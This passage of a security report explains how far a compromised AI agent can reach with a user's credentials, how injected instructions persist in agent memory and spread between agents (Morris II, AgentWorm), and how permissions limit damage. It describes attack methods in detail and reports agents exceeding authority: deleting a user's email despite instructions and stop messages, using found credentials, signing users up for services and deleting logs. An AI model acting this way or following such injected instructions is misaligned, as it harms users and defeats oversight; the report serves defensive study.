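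## What a compromised agent can reach with the user's credentials

The damage from an injection, a poisoned workflow or a runaway loop depends on the agent's reach, which is everything it can read, change, spend or pass on, directly or through further access it obtains. Indirect access is easy to overlook. For example, an assistant that can only read mail may still let an attacker into a customer database if someone once emailed the user the password.

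In its guidance on agents that use its cloud, AWS tells customers to assume that an agent can do anything its permissions allow. It also tells them to ask how much harm the agent could do by acting outside its job, as well as what it needs for that job.

### Direct and extended reach

An action is within the agent's direct reach if Dana is allowed to do it, the token's scopes include it, and the agent has a tool that can perform it. If P, S and T are the sets of actions that meet each of these conditions, the direct reach is:

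R₀ = P ∩ S ∩ T

For example, Dana can delete her whole mailbox, but her assistant can't if its token allows only reading and sending, or if it has no tool for deleting.

Some of what the agent can read is itself a credential, or a way to get one. Let O(R) be everything that the access in R is enough to open. The extended reach is the set that results from repeating the following step until it adds nothing new:

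Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ O(Rₖ)

The three conditions on direct reach don't apply to these later steps. If the assistant finds a database password in one of Dana's files, anyone who uses the password gets all the permissions that come with it, whatever the scope of her file token. An administrator who approves a short list of scopes is therefore approving the direct reach, probably without having seen the extended reach.

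Some steps require access to two things at once. For example, if a website requires a code from Dana's phone before she can choose a new password, access to her mailbox isn't enough to take over the account.

### A graph for Dana's assistant

A graph can show the extended reach, with a point for each account or data store and an arrow wherever access to one gives access to another. The table shows this reach for a simplified set of Dana's work accounts and data, adding one kind of access at a time. In the starting case, she has not signed in to the cloud account on her laptop.

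| Access added | What it opens directly | What that opens in turn | New places | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only mail | Her mailbox | Nothing, if no data can leave | 1 | 1 |
| Sending mail | Messages in her name | Supplier's portal, travel site, project tracker | 3 | 4 |
| Files | Her file storage | Test database | 2 | 6 |
| Shell | Her laptop | Code repository, package registry, staff website | 4 | 10 |
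| Cloud sign-in | The cloud account | Customer database, payment service | 3 | 13 |

With read-only mail, the assistant can read contracts, invoices, years of private messages, and the password-reset links that many websites email when someone claims to have forgotten a password. An attacker can request a reset for Dana's account on the supplier's portal, but the link goes to her mailbox, and the attacker still has to get it out of there. The table applies only if a read-only assistant has no way to send anything to an outsider. If its replies could load images from any website, as Copilot's nearly could in the EchoLeak attack, read-only mail would be enough for an attacker to reach all four places.

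Permission to send email gives the assistant access to no new data, but it lets the assistant forward the reset links. The attacker can then take over the portal, the travel site and the project tracker, none of which requires a second proof of identity. The attacker can also write to people who trust Dana. A message from her real address asking a colleague to share a folder could give the attacker access to places that aren't in the graph.

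With file access, the agent can also reach the documents Dana can open and any credentials people have left in them. In this example, a colleague has saved the key to a test database in a setup guide. Developers do this both by accident and for convenience. AWS (2026) warned in a security bulletin that a flaw in one of its own MCP servers might let attackers obtain the archive of a workspace the server had scanned, including any credentials in it.

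The shell adds the most to what an attacker can reach, because it lets the assistant run almost any program as Dana. The set T is then no longer a short list of chosen tools, and an attacker needs only to get a command into the agent's plan. The AI Now Institute describes an exploit in which injected instructions led an agent to run an attacker's commands on the host machine. From Dana's laptop, the attacker can use her saved login for the repository. A change to the code there triggers an automatic release to a public package registry, so the attack can spread to everyone who installs her team's software, as it did with Cline.

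Dana has already signed in to the cloud account on her laptop, so giving the agent a shell adds seven places it can reach, and giving it cloud access afterwards adds none. Smith (2026), in *Your Coding Agent Found Your AWS Credentials*, describes a similar case from the identity company HYPR. An engineer was doing design work with an agent that needed details about the company's AWS environment. The engineer had already signed in to AWS from the command line, so the agent used those credentials. This is a single story from a vendor that sells a related product, but the setup is ordinary.

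The order of the additions matters too. If Dana's assistant had only a shell, a program it ran could probably copy the session cookies from her browser, including the one for her mail. An attacker could then use her mailbox to get into the three websites and her files to get into the test database, so the shell alone would give access to all 13 places. The careful scopes on her mail and file tokens would be little protection against someone who could run code on her laptop.

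Counting the places an agent can reach is a crude measure because it gives a travel site the same weight as a customer database. Weighting them by potential harm would make shell access look even worse, since it leads to the customer database, the payment service and the code that other people install. An employer could get a different result for someone who keeps nothing on a laptop but has a mailbox full of password reset links.

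### A token, a browser and a shell

A delegated token usually gives access to one service, which enforces the token's scopes regardless of the model's output. A compromised agent with a token for reading mail can reach further only by using what it finds in the mail.

A logged-in browser has no list of scopes, so the agent can use nearly everything that Dana's signed-in sites offer her, including account settings and export buttons that a token might not have covered. Olejnik, a security researcher, writes of these browsers that text can be mistaken for a trusted command and "executed with the user's power". Some sites add their own limits, such as a bank that requires the password again before a transfer.

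An agent with a shell can reach local files, saved keys and other programs as well as websites. It can also bypass narrower connections set up for it. AWS recommends that agents use its cloud through MCP servers, which add controls and monitoring, but notes that an agent with a shell can call AWS services directly. The credentials the agent finds are often powerful because developers tend to use their own administrator roles. AWS explains that people got such broad permissions on the assumption that they would use judgment before deleting something, but an agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds.

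When an agent has several of these connections, the one with the broadest access largely determines what it can reach. Replacing Dana's mail password with a narrow token would help a great deal if mail were the assistant's only connection, but it helps much less while the assistant can also use her browser.

### What the browser tests exposed

A compromised agent with access to the user's browser can also reach login credentials stored in the user's accounts. LayerX tested six AI browser tools, which eSecurity Planet's *BioShocking AI* identifies as ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser, Fellou and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that all six opened the user's work repository on GitHub, copied login credentials from it and sent them to the attacker. None flagged the theft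 as a violation of its rules.

The browser could reach the repository directly because the user had logged in to GitHub. The stolen text stood in for SSH credentials, which people use to log in to servers from a command line. With real credentials, the attacker could have logged in to servers from another computer without the browser or the agent, even after the user closed the browser.

LayerX used a harmless text file, so the tests exposed no working credentials. The company warns that the same attack could target any site where the user was logged in, and eSecurity Planet lists email, code repositories and password managers as possible targets. However, LayerX demonstrated the attack only on the repository, and a password manager that requires the master password again would be harder to reach.

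LayerX told the vendors about the problem in October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026), and published the results in June 2026, so the tested versions were at least eight months old at publication. LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic tried to fix it but failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and the three smaller companies didn't respond.

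### One agent's role that opened the others

An agent with its own account can also have a very wide reach. On October 8, 2026, Zenity Labs published AgentCorruption, an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS platform for running AI agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how an attacker could chat with one publicly available agent and, through it, reach all the AgentCore agents in the same AWS account and region.

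Each agent on the platform runs in its own small virtual machine and has an execution role, which is a set of AWS permissions. A service inside the virtual machine gives the agent's software temporary credentials for the role. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch the credentials and send them to a server they controlled. It did so, and the credentials also worked on the researchers' own computer.

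The virtual machine kept the agent separate from the others, but the default role did not. Its permissions covered AgentCore resources across the region, and they allowed the researchers to:

- list all the agents there and download their software, including source code;
- send requests to internal agents that their owners had never opened to the public;
- read private conversations from all users and sessions;
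- change conversation histories and the agents' long-term memory, which could outlast the stolen credentials;
- retrieve API keys and other secrets for services connected to the agents.

This role was the agent's own. An attacker could reach users' private conversations and keys to other services without starting from a user's login or delegated token. Suppose Dana's employer ran a public help-desk agent and an internal staff assistant on this platform, both with the default role. A stranger could have started with the help desk and read what Dana had told the staff assistant, without sending her an email. Giving an agent a separate identity changes where an attack starts, but how far it gets depends on that identity's permissions. Cornelißen notes that a narrow role for each agent would have limited the damage to the first one.

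Zenity Labs reported the access to credentials to AWS on December 25, 2025, and the broad role on January 12, 2026. In February AWS made the credential service stricter for newly deployed agents, which made the credentials harder to get. In April it closed the credentials report as "informative". The default role was still unchanged on June 22, but by September 29 AWS had cut it back considerably, and it could no longer call other agents, read private conversations or retrieve secrets from AWS's main secrets store.

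AWS doesn't consider this a vulnerability and told reporters that the research showed "expected and documented behavior". It has a point, because customers could attach a narrower role, and AWS advises them to limit what an agent can do. But the default matters because busy customers keep it, and the later cuts suggest that agents didn't need all those permissions. The research doesn't establish how many companies had a public agent with the default role.

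Unit 42 had already found that AgentCore's starter toolkit created roles with broad privileges across the AWS account, which it called "Agent God Mode". SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* dates that finding to April 8, 2026, and quotes AWS's reply that such roles "should never be used in a production system". *Experts say they were able to create a rogue agent* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports a comparable problem on Google's platform, where someone with a single edit permission could create a rogue agent, and one compromised agent could take over every other agent in the project.

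### How the three routes use that reach

An agent has the same permissions whether the cause is a prompt injection, a poisoned workflow or a runaway loop, but the typical harm differs. The workflow column also covers workflows that outsiders can trigger.

| Harm | Injection | Poisoned or open workflow | Runaway loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The attacker chooses which data to steal | Bundled code can also collect saved credentials, perhaps on every run | Usually small, unless the agent repeatedly sends or posts private material |
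| Unwanted changes | Deleted files, altered records, new sharing settings | The same, plus altered software releases | Duplicate orders, repeated edits or a long series of deletions |
| Availability | Loss of data or of access to an account | Data that the attacker has encrypted | Exhausted quotas and overloaded systems |
| Money | A payment or purchase for the attacker | Cloud services bought with stolen keys | Model charges, cloud charges and repeated purchases |
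| Third parties | Fraudulent messages from a trusted address | Harm to people who install the software or share the agent | Repeated messages and heavy traffic to other people's services |

One attack can affect several rows. In *Inside the Agent Stack*, Salameh describes a poisoned tool that copies new sales leads out of a company and encrypts them in its customer database. The company would lose both the secrecy and the use of the leads. Restoring the database from a backup would recover only their use.

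For Dana, the secrecy row probably matters most in an injection, while the money and availability rows probably matter most in a loop. But loops can also cause serious changes, as can agents that make an ordinary mistake and keep going.

SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, on February 23, 2026. Yue had asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. The agent had followed this procedure for weeks on a test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the software compressed the material to fit the model's context. The agent kept deleting emails after she told it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

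It isn't clear that the agent was looping, since clearing a large inbox can take many different calls. But Yue's message telling it to stop wasn't an enforced limit, and the agent had permission to delete emails even though her instructions ruled that out. SmarterArticles also cites an October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of test runs. The rate may be very different in everyday use than in the study's scenarios.

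Even without an attacker or a runaway loop, an agent trying to finish a job may use whatever credentials it comes across. The agent at HYPR used the engineer's AWS login because it needed information. Smith (2026), in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, reports that Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. It fixed the problem but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had changed.

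### Why the logs may name the user

Suppose Dana's employer discovers that someone sent a confidential contract to a stranger at 7:04 one morning. The mail service's log lists a sent message, the time and Dana's account. A service can record only the identity attached to the credential it receives. If Dana's AI assistant used her browser session or a login saved on her laptop, its request came from the same machine and carried the same credential as her own requests, so the log doesn't show which of them sent the message.

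Microsoft's on-behalf-of tokens identify the agent as well as the user, and AWS has a similar arrangement. The MCP servers that AWS operates add a label to every call they pass on to another AWS service, and callers can't forge it. Companies can use the label to apply different rules to agents and people. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add the labels itself and trust that nobody has altered the server's code. Calls that an agent makes directly to AWS from a shell have no such label.

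A label is therefore good evidence that an agent made a call, but unlabeled calls don't necessarily come from a person. An investigator who searched only for labeled calls could miss the ones an attacker made through Dana's shell.

Even a reliable label doesn't identify whose instruction the agent was following. The log could list Dana as the user and the assistant as the actor but omit the stranger whose email caused the message. To find that email, her employer would need the assistant's records, including the text in its context before it called the mail tool. Without those records, the employer might never learn whether the cause was an injection, a faulty skill or a mistake by the model.

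This also makes attacks harder to detect. Many security systems flag departures from a person's usual behavior, such as a login from another country or a download of thousands of files. Dana's assistant reads hundreds of messages while she is asleep, so her account's normal activity already looks odd. If the security team relaxes its alerts to allow for this, a thief who does the same things can go unnoticed. A local agent doesn't cause an unfamiliar login either, because it works from her usual laptop.

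An agent with its own role and a narrow job can be easier to monitor. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Execution Role Used Outside Its Runtime* explains that these roles normally make only a few kinds of call, to run models, use AgentCore and record the agent's activity. Its detection rule ignores those calls and looks for others, so retrieving keys from AWS's main store for secrets would stand out. But several steps in AgentCorruption, such as calling other agents and reading their conversations, used AgentCore's own functions, so a rule with those exclusions could miss them. The log would also name the first agent's role as the caller, even though a person with stolen credentials made the requests.

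Misleading records can put the blame on the wrong person. Dana's manager might reasonably conclude from the mail log that Dana had leaked the contract. Dana could say she was asleep, but people can schedule messages in advance. Asking the assistant wouldn't settle it either. When Yue asked her agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. The model generated that answer when she asked, and may have had no reliable record of why it had started deleting.

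The agent may also be able to change the evidence. The Codex agent that reportedly ran up a $78,000 bill is also said to have deleted most of its logs, which is possible when an agent's shell can write to the log folder. A dishonest employee could also send a contract to a competitor and blame a prompt injection. The employer would have trouble telling that employee from Dana without a copy of the assistant's prompts and tool calls that neither the employee nor the assistant could alter.

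## How a compromise persists and spreads to other agents

An injected instruction normally stops working when the session ends, because the next session starts with a fresh context. It lasts longer if the agent copies it somewhere that a program will read later. An agent with its user's permissions can usually write to several such places.

### Where an instruction can survive

Many agents have a long-term memory, which consists of notes that the software can load into later sessions. Suppose an email gets Dana's assistant to note that she wants a certain address copied on every contract. Even if she deletes the email the same day, the note might still affect a contract she sends six months later.

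The assistant could also put the instruction in a configuration file such as AGENTS.md or in a scheduled task. If it created a forwarding rule in Dana's mail account, the mail service would carry out the rule, so her new mail would go to the attacker even while the assistant was switched off.

The compromise persists or spreads only if a model follows what is in the memory, file or task. But *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve memories without verifying their origin. A stranger's claim can therefore look like something Dana told the assistant herself.

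In an experiment in *ZoneClaw* (2026), a user asked an OpenClaw agent to read all unread email and update its memory file. The inbox contained three useful values to remember and a fake IT notice about a new procedure for outgoing mail. The agent saved all four. In a later session, it treated the notice as an established procedure and added the attacker's chosen address to the recipients of an email. In a repeat of the test, a monitor that examined changes to the memory file let the false procedure through.

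An agent's memory can be updated without the user asking. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that text can also enter memory when the agent follows standing instructions to save things, when the software compresses a long conversation, or when the agent turns a finished task into a procedure for next time.

### How often poisoned memories work

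For a poisoned memory to do harm, the agent must save it, retrieve it in a later session and act on it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues tested these stages separately on six models in *Hidden in Memory* (2026). They hid instructions in news articles, legal filings, code and other documents to try to make an assistant save a false memory about its user, such as that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address.

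The table gives results for three of the models on the 200 cases meant to change an agent's actions. The figures for retrieval and use come from a smaller set of later requests on a topic related to the false memory.

| Stage | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves the false memory | 91.5% | 67.0% | 6.5% |
| A later session retrieves it | 96% | 95% | 94% |
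| The agent acts on it once retrieved | 79% | 89% | 60% |

The paper's abstract highlights the last stage, where the six models' rates ranged from 60% to 89%. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns against reading such a figure as the success rate of the whole attack. Multiplying the three rates for Sonnet 4.6 gives less than 4%. Across the six models, Pulipaka and colleagues put the success rate of the whole attack at 3.0% to 66.0% when the later request was related to the memory, and at no more than 5.0% when it wasn't.

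An attacker can make the agent more likely to retrieve a planted memory by wording it to resemble requests the user is likely to make. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an attack in which the memory has no effect until the user asks for something as ordinary as sending an email.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some of their attacks on live products. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude with Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked, so the test shows that deployed products are vulnerable but not how often an attack would succeed. Warnings in the standing instructions helped some models much more than others. With one optimized warning, Kimi K2.6 saved 6.2% of false memories about preferences and behavior, down from 95.0%, but attacks adapted to the warning raised the share to 64.6%.

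Sonnet 4.6 did much worse in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), where the attacker could send only one email and got no feedback. An attack counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, kept it out of its reply to the user, and let it affect later behavior. Attacks succeeded in 71.4% of 56 cases with Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, and in 87.5% with GPT-5.4 on OpenClaw. The tasks and software differed from those in *Hidden in Memory*, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Sonnet's 6.5% clearly doesn't hold for every attack.

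### How an instruction spreads

An injection can also tell the agent to pass the instruction on. If Dana's assistant fell for one, it could spread as follows:

1. The assistant reads the attacker's email and saves an instruction to include a certain passage in future messages.
2. It copies the passage, which contains the same instruction, into a reply to Dana's supplier.
3. Dana's account sends the reply. The supplier's mail filter sees a genuine message from a known contact.
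4. The supplier's assistant reads the message, saves the instruction and starts adding the passage to its own mail.

The attacker has to write only the first email. After that, every message comes from someone the recipient knows.

The number of infected agents grows only if each one infects more than one other, on average, before someone stops it. Suppose an infected agent writes to n different people, a share a of them have an agent that reads their mail automatically, and each of those agents becomes infected with probability p. The average number of new infections is:

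R = n · a · p

If Dana's assistant writes to 20 people, 30% of them have such an agent and 10% of the attempts succeed, R is 0.6 and the chain tends to die out. If 20% succeed, R is 1.2, and one infection leads to an average of about six new ones in the tenth round and 38 in the twentieth. Discovering each infection after ten messages instead of 20 would bring R back to 0.6.

This calculation treats all agents as alike. Matsuoka gives an invented example with two groups. An infected agent with broad messaging access infects, on average, 0.75 agents in its own group and 0.40 in a more isolated group. An infected agent in the isolated group infects 0.45 in its own group and 0.55 in the well-connected one. Neither group could sustain an outbreak alone, but because they infect each other, infections grow by about 9% per round. A company that tested only its own agents could therefore miss an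 outbreak that depended on its suppliers' agents.

### Morris II

In 2024, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi were the first to demonstrate a self-spreading prompt, which they called Morris II. It targeted email assistants that store incoming messages and look up relevant ones when drafting a reply. The prompt contained instructions to copy the prompt into the reply and add private information from the user's mail. The recipient's assistant then stored the reply and could spread the prompt again when drafting replies of its own.

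According to Matsuoka, the researchers tested it on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose email became public after its collapse. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. At that rate, an infected assistant would have to write to more than five others for the outbreak to grow, even if every recipient used the same vulnerable software. In a chain of 20 hops, the prompt kept copying itself and leaking data nearly 100% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 64% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

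The researchers tested Morris II in a controlled setting, on email programs they had built themselves. In some versions, a person still had to send the draft. The leaked information went to the next people in the chain, so the attacker would not necessarily have received it. Morris II also depended on the assistant retrieving the stored message again, so it had less control over its host than a prompt that rewrites an agent's configuration.

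### AgentWorm

In *AgentWorm* (first posted in March 2026), Zhang, Wei and colleagues attacked unmodified OpenClaw agents. They infected one agent by hand and let it approach another through a simulated chat channel. The infected agent could share a link to a web page with setup instructions, recommend a malicious skill, or send the instructions directly. If the target hesitated, it could keep arguing for up to eight turns and make up to three attempts.

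A successful attack changed the target's AGENTS.md file in two places. One change made the agent start every session by carrying out the attacker's task, such as collecting information about the computer or fetching new orders from a website. The other made it pass on the attacker's instructions whenever it was active in a shared chat. A trial counted as a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart, and then included the instructions in a reply to a harmless message.

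The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models, and success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax M2.5. The researchers also ran 30 chains of up to five hops for each route, using their default model, MiniMax, which was the easiest to infect.

| Route | Success, all five models | Success, MiniMax only | Success per hop in a chain | Average chain length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
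| Web page | 51% | 66% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Malicious skill | 82% | 91% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Direct message | 55% | 96% | 74% | 3.0 |

Direct messages worked best on MiniMax at first but held up worst over several hops. Each agent had to restate the instructions, which became vaguer and less authoritative with each copy, whereas a link or a skill stays the same however many agents pass it on.

In a separate test, the instructions were still in the file after five restarts in all 90 infections, and no agent removed them on its own.

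To estimate how fast the worm spreads, the researchers assumed that each infected agent meets five new agents per round. Multiplying this by the success rate gives between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent per round, depending on the model. In their simulation of 40,000 agents, cleaning up half of the infections in every round still left 37% to 58% of the agents infected, because a cleaned agent could catch the worm again. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of contacts. With one contact per round, the same cleanup ended the outbreak.

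The estimate may be too low in one respect, because it uses the rate at which all three stages succeeded, and an agent can spread the instructions without carrying out the attacker's task. Kimi K2.5 often blocked the task but still passed on the instructions in 55% of trials. When the researchers restricted which commands the agents could run, none of the tasks succeeded, but 70% of the targets still spread the worm. Running the agents' tools in a sandbox stopped the worm completely, because changes to AGENTS.md disappeared when the session ended. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configurations the researchers could read had the sandbox turned on.

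In most other respects the setup favored the attacker. Zhang, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, that people might notice an agent asking others to edit their configuration, and that not everyone uses the default settings. They expect a real outbreak to spread more slowly and succeed less often at each hop.

### Crossing from one platform to another

A self-spreading prompt may be able to move between products because it needs only an agent that reads messages, saves text and sends messages, whereas an ordinary computer worm usually exploits a flaw in particular software. Zhang, Wei and colleagues adapted their malicious skill from OpenClaw to a different system, Hermes Agent. They had to rewrite it because Hermes scans new skills and blocked the original. The rewritten skill succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw with the same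 model.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) describes a prompt that spread between agent platforms without being adapted to each one. Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent systems, which they don't name because the developers were still working on fixes. Their main target was a file that an agent checks at regular intervals for work to do. Once the agent had copied the attacker's text into this file, the next scheduled check loaded the text into the model's context, and the agent sent it to a shared channel. Another agent read it there and saved it in turn. The prompt could therefore spread while nobody was using the agents, at a speed set mainly by how often they checked the file.

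Zha and Wang addressed the fading that limited AgentWorm's direct messages by having language models repeatedly rewrite the prompt until its meaning survived summarizing and paraphrasing. The prompt then spread through chains of three hops, both within each system and across different systems, with no human action after the first message.

The study reports a 100% success rate per hop for two older models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but doesn't give the number of trials. The result is therefore good evidence that the attack is possible, but not of how reliably it works. Zha and Wang say that not every installation is exploitable, because the risk depends on settings, channels and permissions. In one of the systems, an agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but couldn't spread the worm, while an agent that couldn't write files spread it but didn't stay infected.

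### Whether this has happened outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents an uncontrolled outbreak of a self-spreading prompt. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no case of a hidden instruction reaching many agents and causing large-scale destruction. That finding doesn't cover smaller or less destructive cases, such as a prompt that spread through a few dozen mailboxes and only leaked data.

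Conventional worms have already used agents' configuration files to persist. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, which compromised about 323 packages on npm in May 2026. It added a startup hook to Claude Code's settings and a similar task to a popular code editor, so its credential stealer ran again whenever a developer opened the project. It also copied these settings into other projects on the same computer. The worm spread through ordinary code, and for now this danger is better documented than worms that spread by manipulating a model.

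### Reaching a more privileged agent

A compromise that spreads between agents in one organization can also give the attacker more power. Suppose Dana's assistant can't make payments but can send requests to a finance agent that can. An attacker who has misdirected her assistant can make it request a payment to a new supplier. The finance agent then becomes another confused deputy, because it receives a normal request from a colleague's assistant and uses its own permissions to fulfill it. Unlike in AgentCorruption, the attacker doesn't need a cloud role that covers both agents, because the assistant can already send requests to the finance agent.

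In a demonstration by Zha and Wang, an infected agent that could only handle files and messages passed the attacker's text to an agent that could run commands. The second agent then carried out the attacker's instructions.

Companies sometimes add an agent to review the actions another agent proposes. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain in which one agent did research, a second approved or rejected the proposed action, and a third carried it out. When the researchers replaced the reviewer with a program that forged approvals, every unsafe action went through. This was expected, because the program always approved, but it shows that the third agent had no protection of its own.

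A forged approval hidden in a document was much less effective. It never led the reviewer to approve an unsafe action, but it did lead the reviewer to reject 59% of the legitimate tasks, so the attacker could disrupt the work without gaining any new access.

Safin and colleagues then required each approval to carry a digital signature and had separate software check the action against a written policy. An attacker with the signing key could still forge approvals, but the policy check blocked every unsafe action. A signature shows who approved a request, but the finance agent also needs confirmation that the person or agent is allowed to approve it.

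### Recovering from a compromise

If Dana's assistant has been compromised, the order of the cleanup matters, because a running agent or a stolen credential can undo it:

1. **Stop the agent and everything it has started.** Dana's employer should then save copies of the memory, settings and logs before changing them.
2. **Revoke its access.** The employer should cancel the agent's access and refresh tokens, end Dana's browser sessions, and replace every key or password the agent could have read. Otherwise an attacker with a stolen token could put the instructions back.
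3. **Clear what the agent will read again.** This means checking its memory, configuration files, skills, hooks and schedules, as well as the forwarding rules in the mail account. Matsuoka advises rebuilding these from a trusted source. A recent backup may contain the same false memory, which could be months older than the first sign of trouble.
4. **Reverse its actions.** Dana can restore files, cancel orders and remove new sharing permissions. She also has to warn everyone the agent wrote to, since an infected supplier could send the instruction straight back.

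Some actions can't wait for the fourth step, such as calling the bank if the agent has sent a payment. Matsuoka recommends testing the agent after the cleanup and restoring its permissions gradually.

Changing the password, many people's first response to a hacked account, locks out programs that log in with the password but may not lock out those that use an access token. Some services cancel existing tokens and sessions when the password changes, and others leave them valid. Either way, keys for other services that the attacker found in Dana's files would keep working, and so would a forwarding rule.

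Even if the new password cut off the assistant, Dana would probably notice that it had stopped working and sign it in again. The assistant would then load the same memory. At seven the next morning, it could use the new token Dana had approved to add the attacker's address to another contract.

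## Limiting the damage through permissions and design

Cleaning up after a compromise takes a lot of work, and some of the damage is permanent. Dana's employer could limit the damage beforehand by giving her assistant less access. How much access is safe depends partly on whether language models can ever resist manipulation reliably.

### Whether a resistant model is enough

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while both the agents and their defenses depend on current kinds of language models. They recommend designing the surrounding software so that the system stays secure even when the model follows an injected instruction.

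Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue informally in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether an action is appropriate depends on facts such as who sent a request and who approved it. An attacker can invent a fact that would justify the action if it were true. Suppose an email asks Dana's assistant for a travel refund and says the head of her department has approved it. If the assistant can't check, it must either believe such emails and sometimes pay a fraudster, or ignore them and sometimes refuse a genuine refund.

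In tests, an automated attacker that manipulated the context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted over 99% of fixed attacks. Training against ordinary injections didn't necessarily help. When the user had asked only for a summary, an open-weight Llama model still sent an email in 54.0% of the cases where a message claimed authority to request one. A version trained to resist injections sent one in 88.2% of those cases.

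The argument assumes that the agent can't check the claim. A finance system that recorded approvals would settle the refund case. The argument also applies to fixed rules in software, since no rule can stop every such attack without blocking some legitimate requests. A rule that the assistant may never pay refunds is reliable because its owner has accepted that legitimate refunds will be blocked too. Fixed rules do let the owner decide in advance which mistakes to risk.

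Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) supports the opposing view, that better models and automated checks are enough for many uses. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions instead of the user. In an outside evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in this mode. Even without auto mode, the average success rate was 0.09%.

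As calculated earlier, zero successes in 720 attempts are still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs also refined the attacks against an older model, so the result is weak evidence of how current models would fare against an attacker who adapts to them. In a separate test, Apollo Research designed attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

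These results can all be right because they cover different situations. A developer whose code has backups might reasonably accept a very low failure rate, though Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. Dana's assistant reads mail from anyone and can send contracts that she can't take back. For actions that can't be undone, a firm limit in the software is worth some lost convenience.

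### Narrower authority

The simplest limit is to give the agent fewer permissions. Microsoft recommends roles that match small units of work, with separate roles for reading and writing. Dana's morning run needs to read mail and save drafts, but not send anything. If her mail service offers a scope for drafts that excludes sending, the run can't forward a contract, and an attacker can't use it to forward password-reset links for her other accounts. The attacker could still tamper with a draft, and Dana might send it without noticing.

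Permissions can also be specific to a task. When Dana asks the assistant to schedule a call with her supplier, it could get a token that covers only her calendar and the supplier's messages. The assistant then couldn't open her contracts with other companies, even if one of those messages contained an injection. This requires a mail service that can restrict a token to one correspondent, and software that can determine which messages the task needs.

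Shorter-lived permissions leave less time for misuse. Microsoft suggests keeping an agent's identity stable but granting extra permissions only while a workflow needs them. Dana could let her assistant send mail for ten minutes while she is at her desk, so that if an injection reached it at seven the next morning, it would not have permission to send. An attack during those ten minutes would still work. A refresh token could also undo the benefit by letting the software renew the permission after she left.

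A service can tie a token to a cryptographic key or a verified machine identity, so a thief can't use the token elsewhere. This would have blocked the step of AgentCorruption in which the researchers used stolen credentials on their own computer. It doesn't help when the attacker gets the agent itself to make the request.

RFC 8693, the token exchange standard by Jones and colleagues, defines an actor claim, a field that identifies the agent acting for the user. A service that reads this field can apply different rules to the agent than to the user. For example, Dana's mail service could let her write to anyone but let her assistant write only to people she had written to before. This wouldn't work if the assistant used her browser session.

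*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) combines several of these measures. Its software gives each helper agent a short-lived token that covers only its part of the task and works only with that agent's identity. In 2,000 simulated cases with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised helper could perform an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed along one broad token. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second.

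Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, and the result largely follows from the setup, which gave each helper exactly the permissions its task required. But it shows that a company can connect more systems without extending what a compromised agent can reach. The hard part is deciding which permissions a vague task such as "deal with my mail" requires.

Even a perfectly narrow token can't prove that the user wanted a particular action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorized. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by separating the record of who gave authority to whom, which is all a token covers, from the record of where information came from.

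If a stranger's email leads the assistant to try to forward a contract, the mail service would need the second record to refuse the request for the right reason.

### Checks on each call

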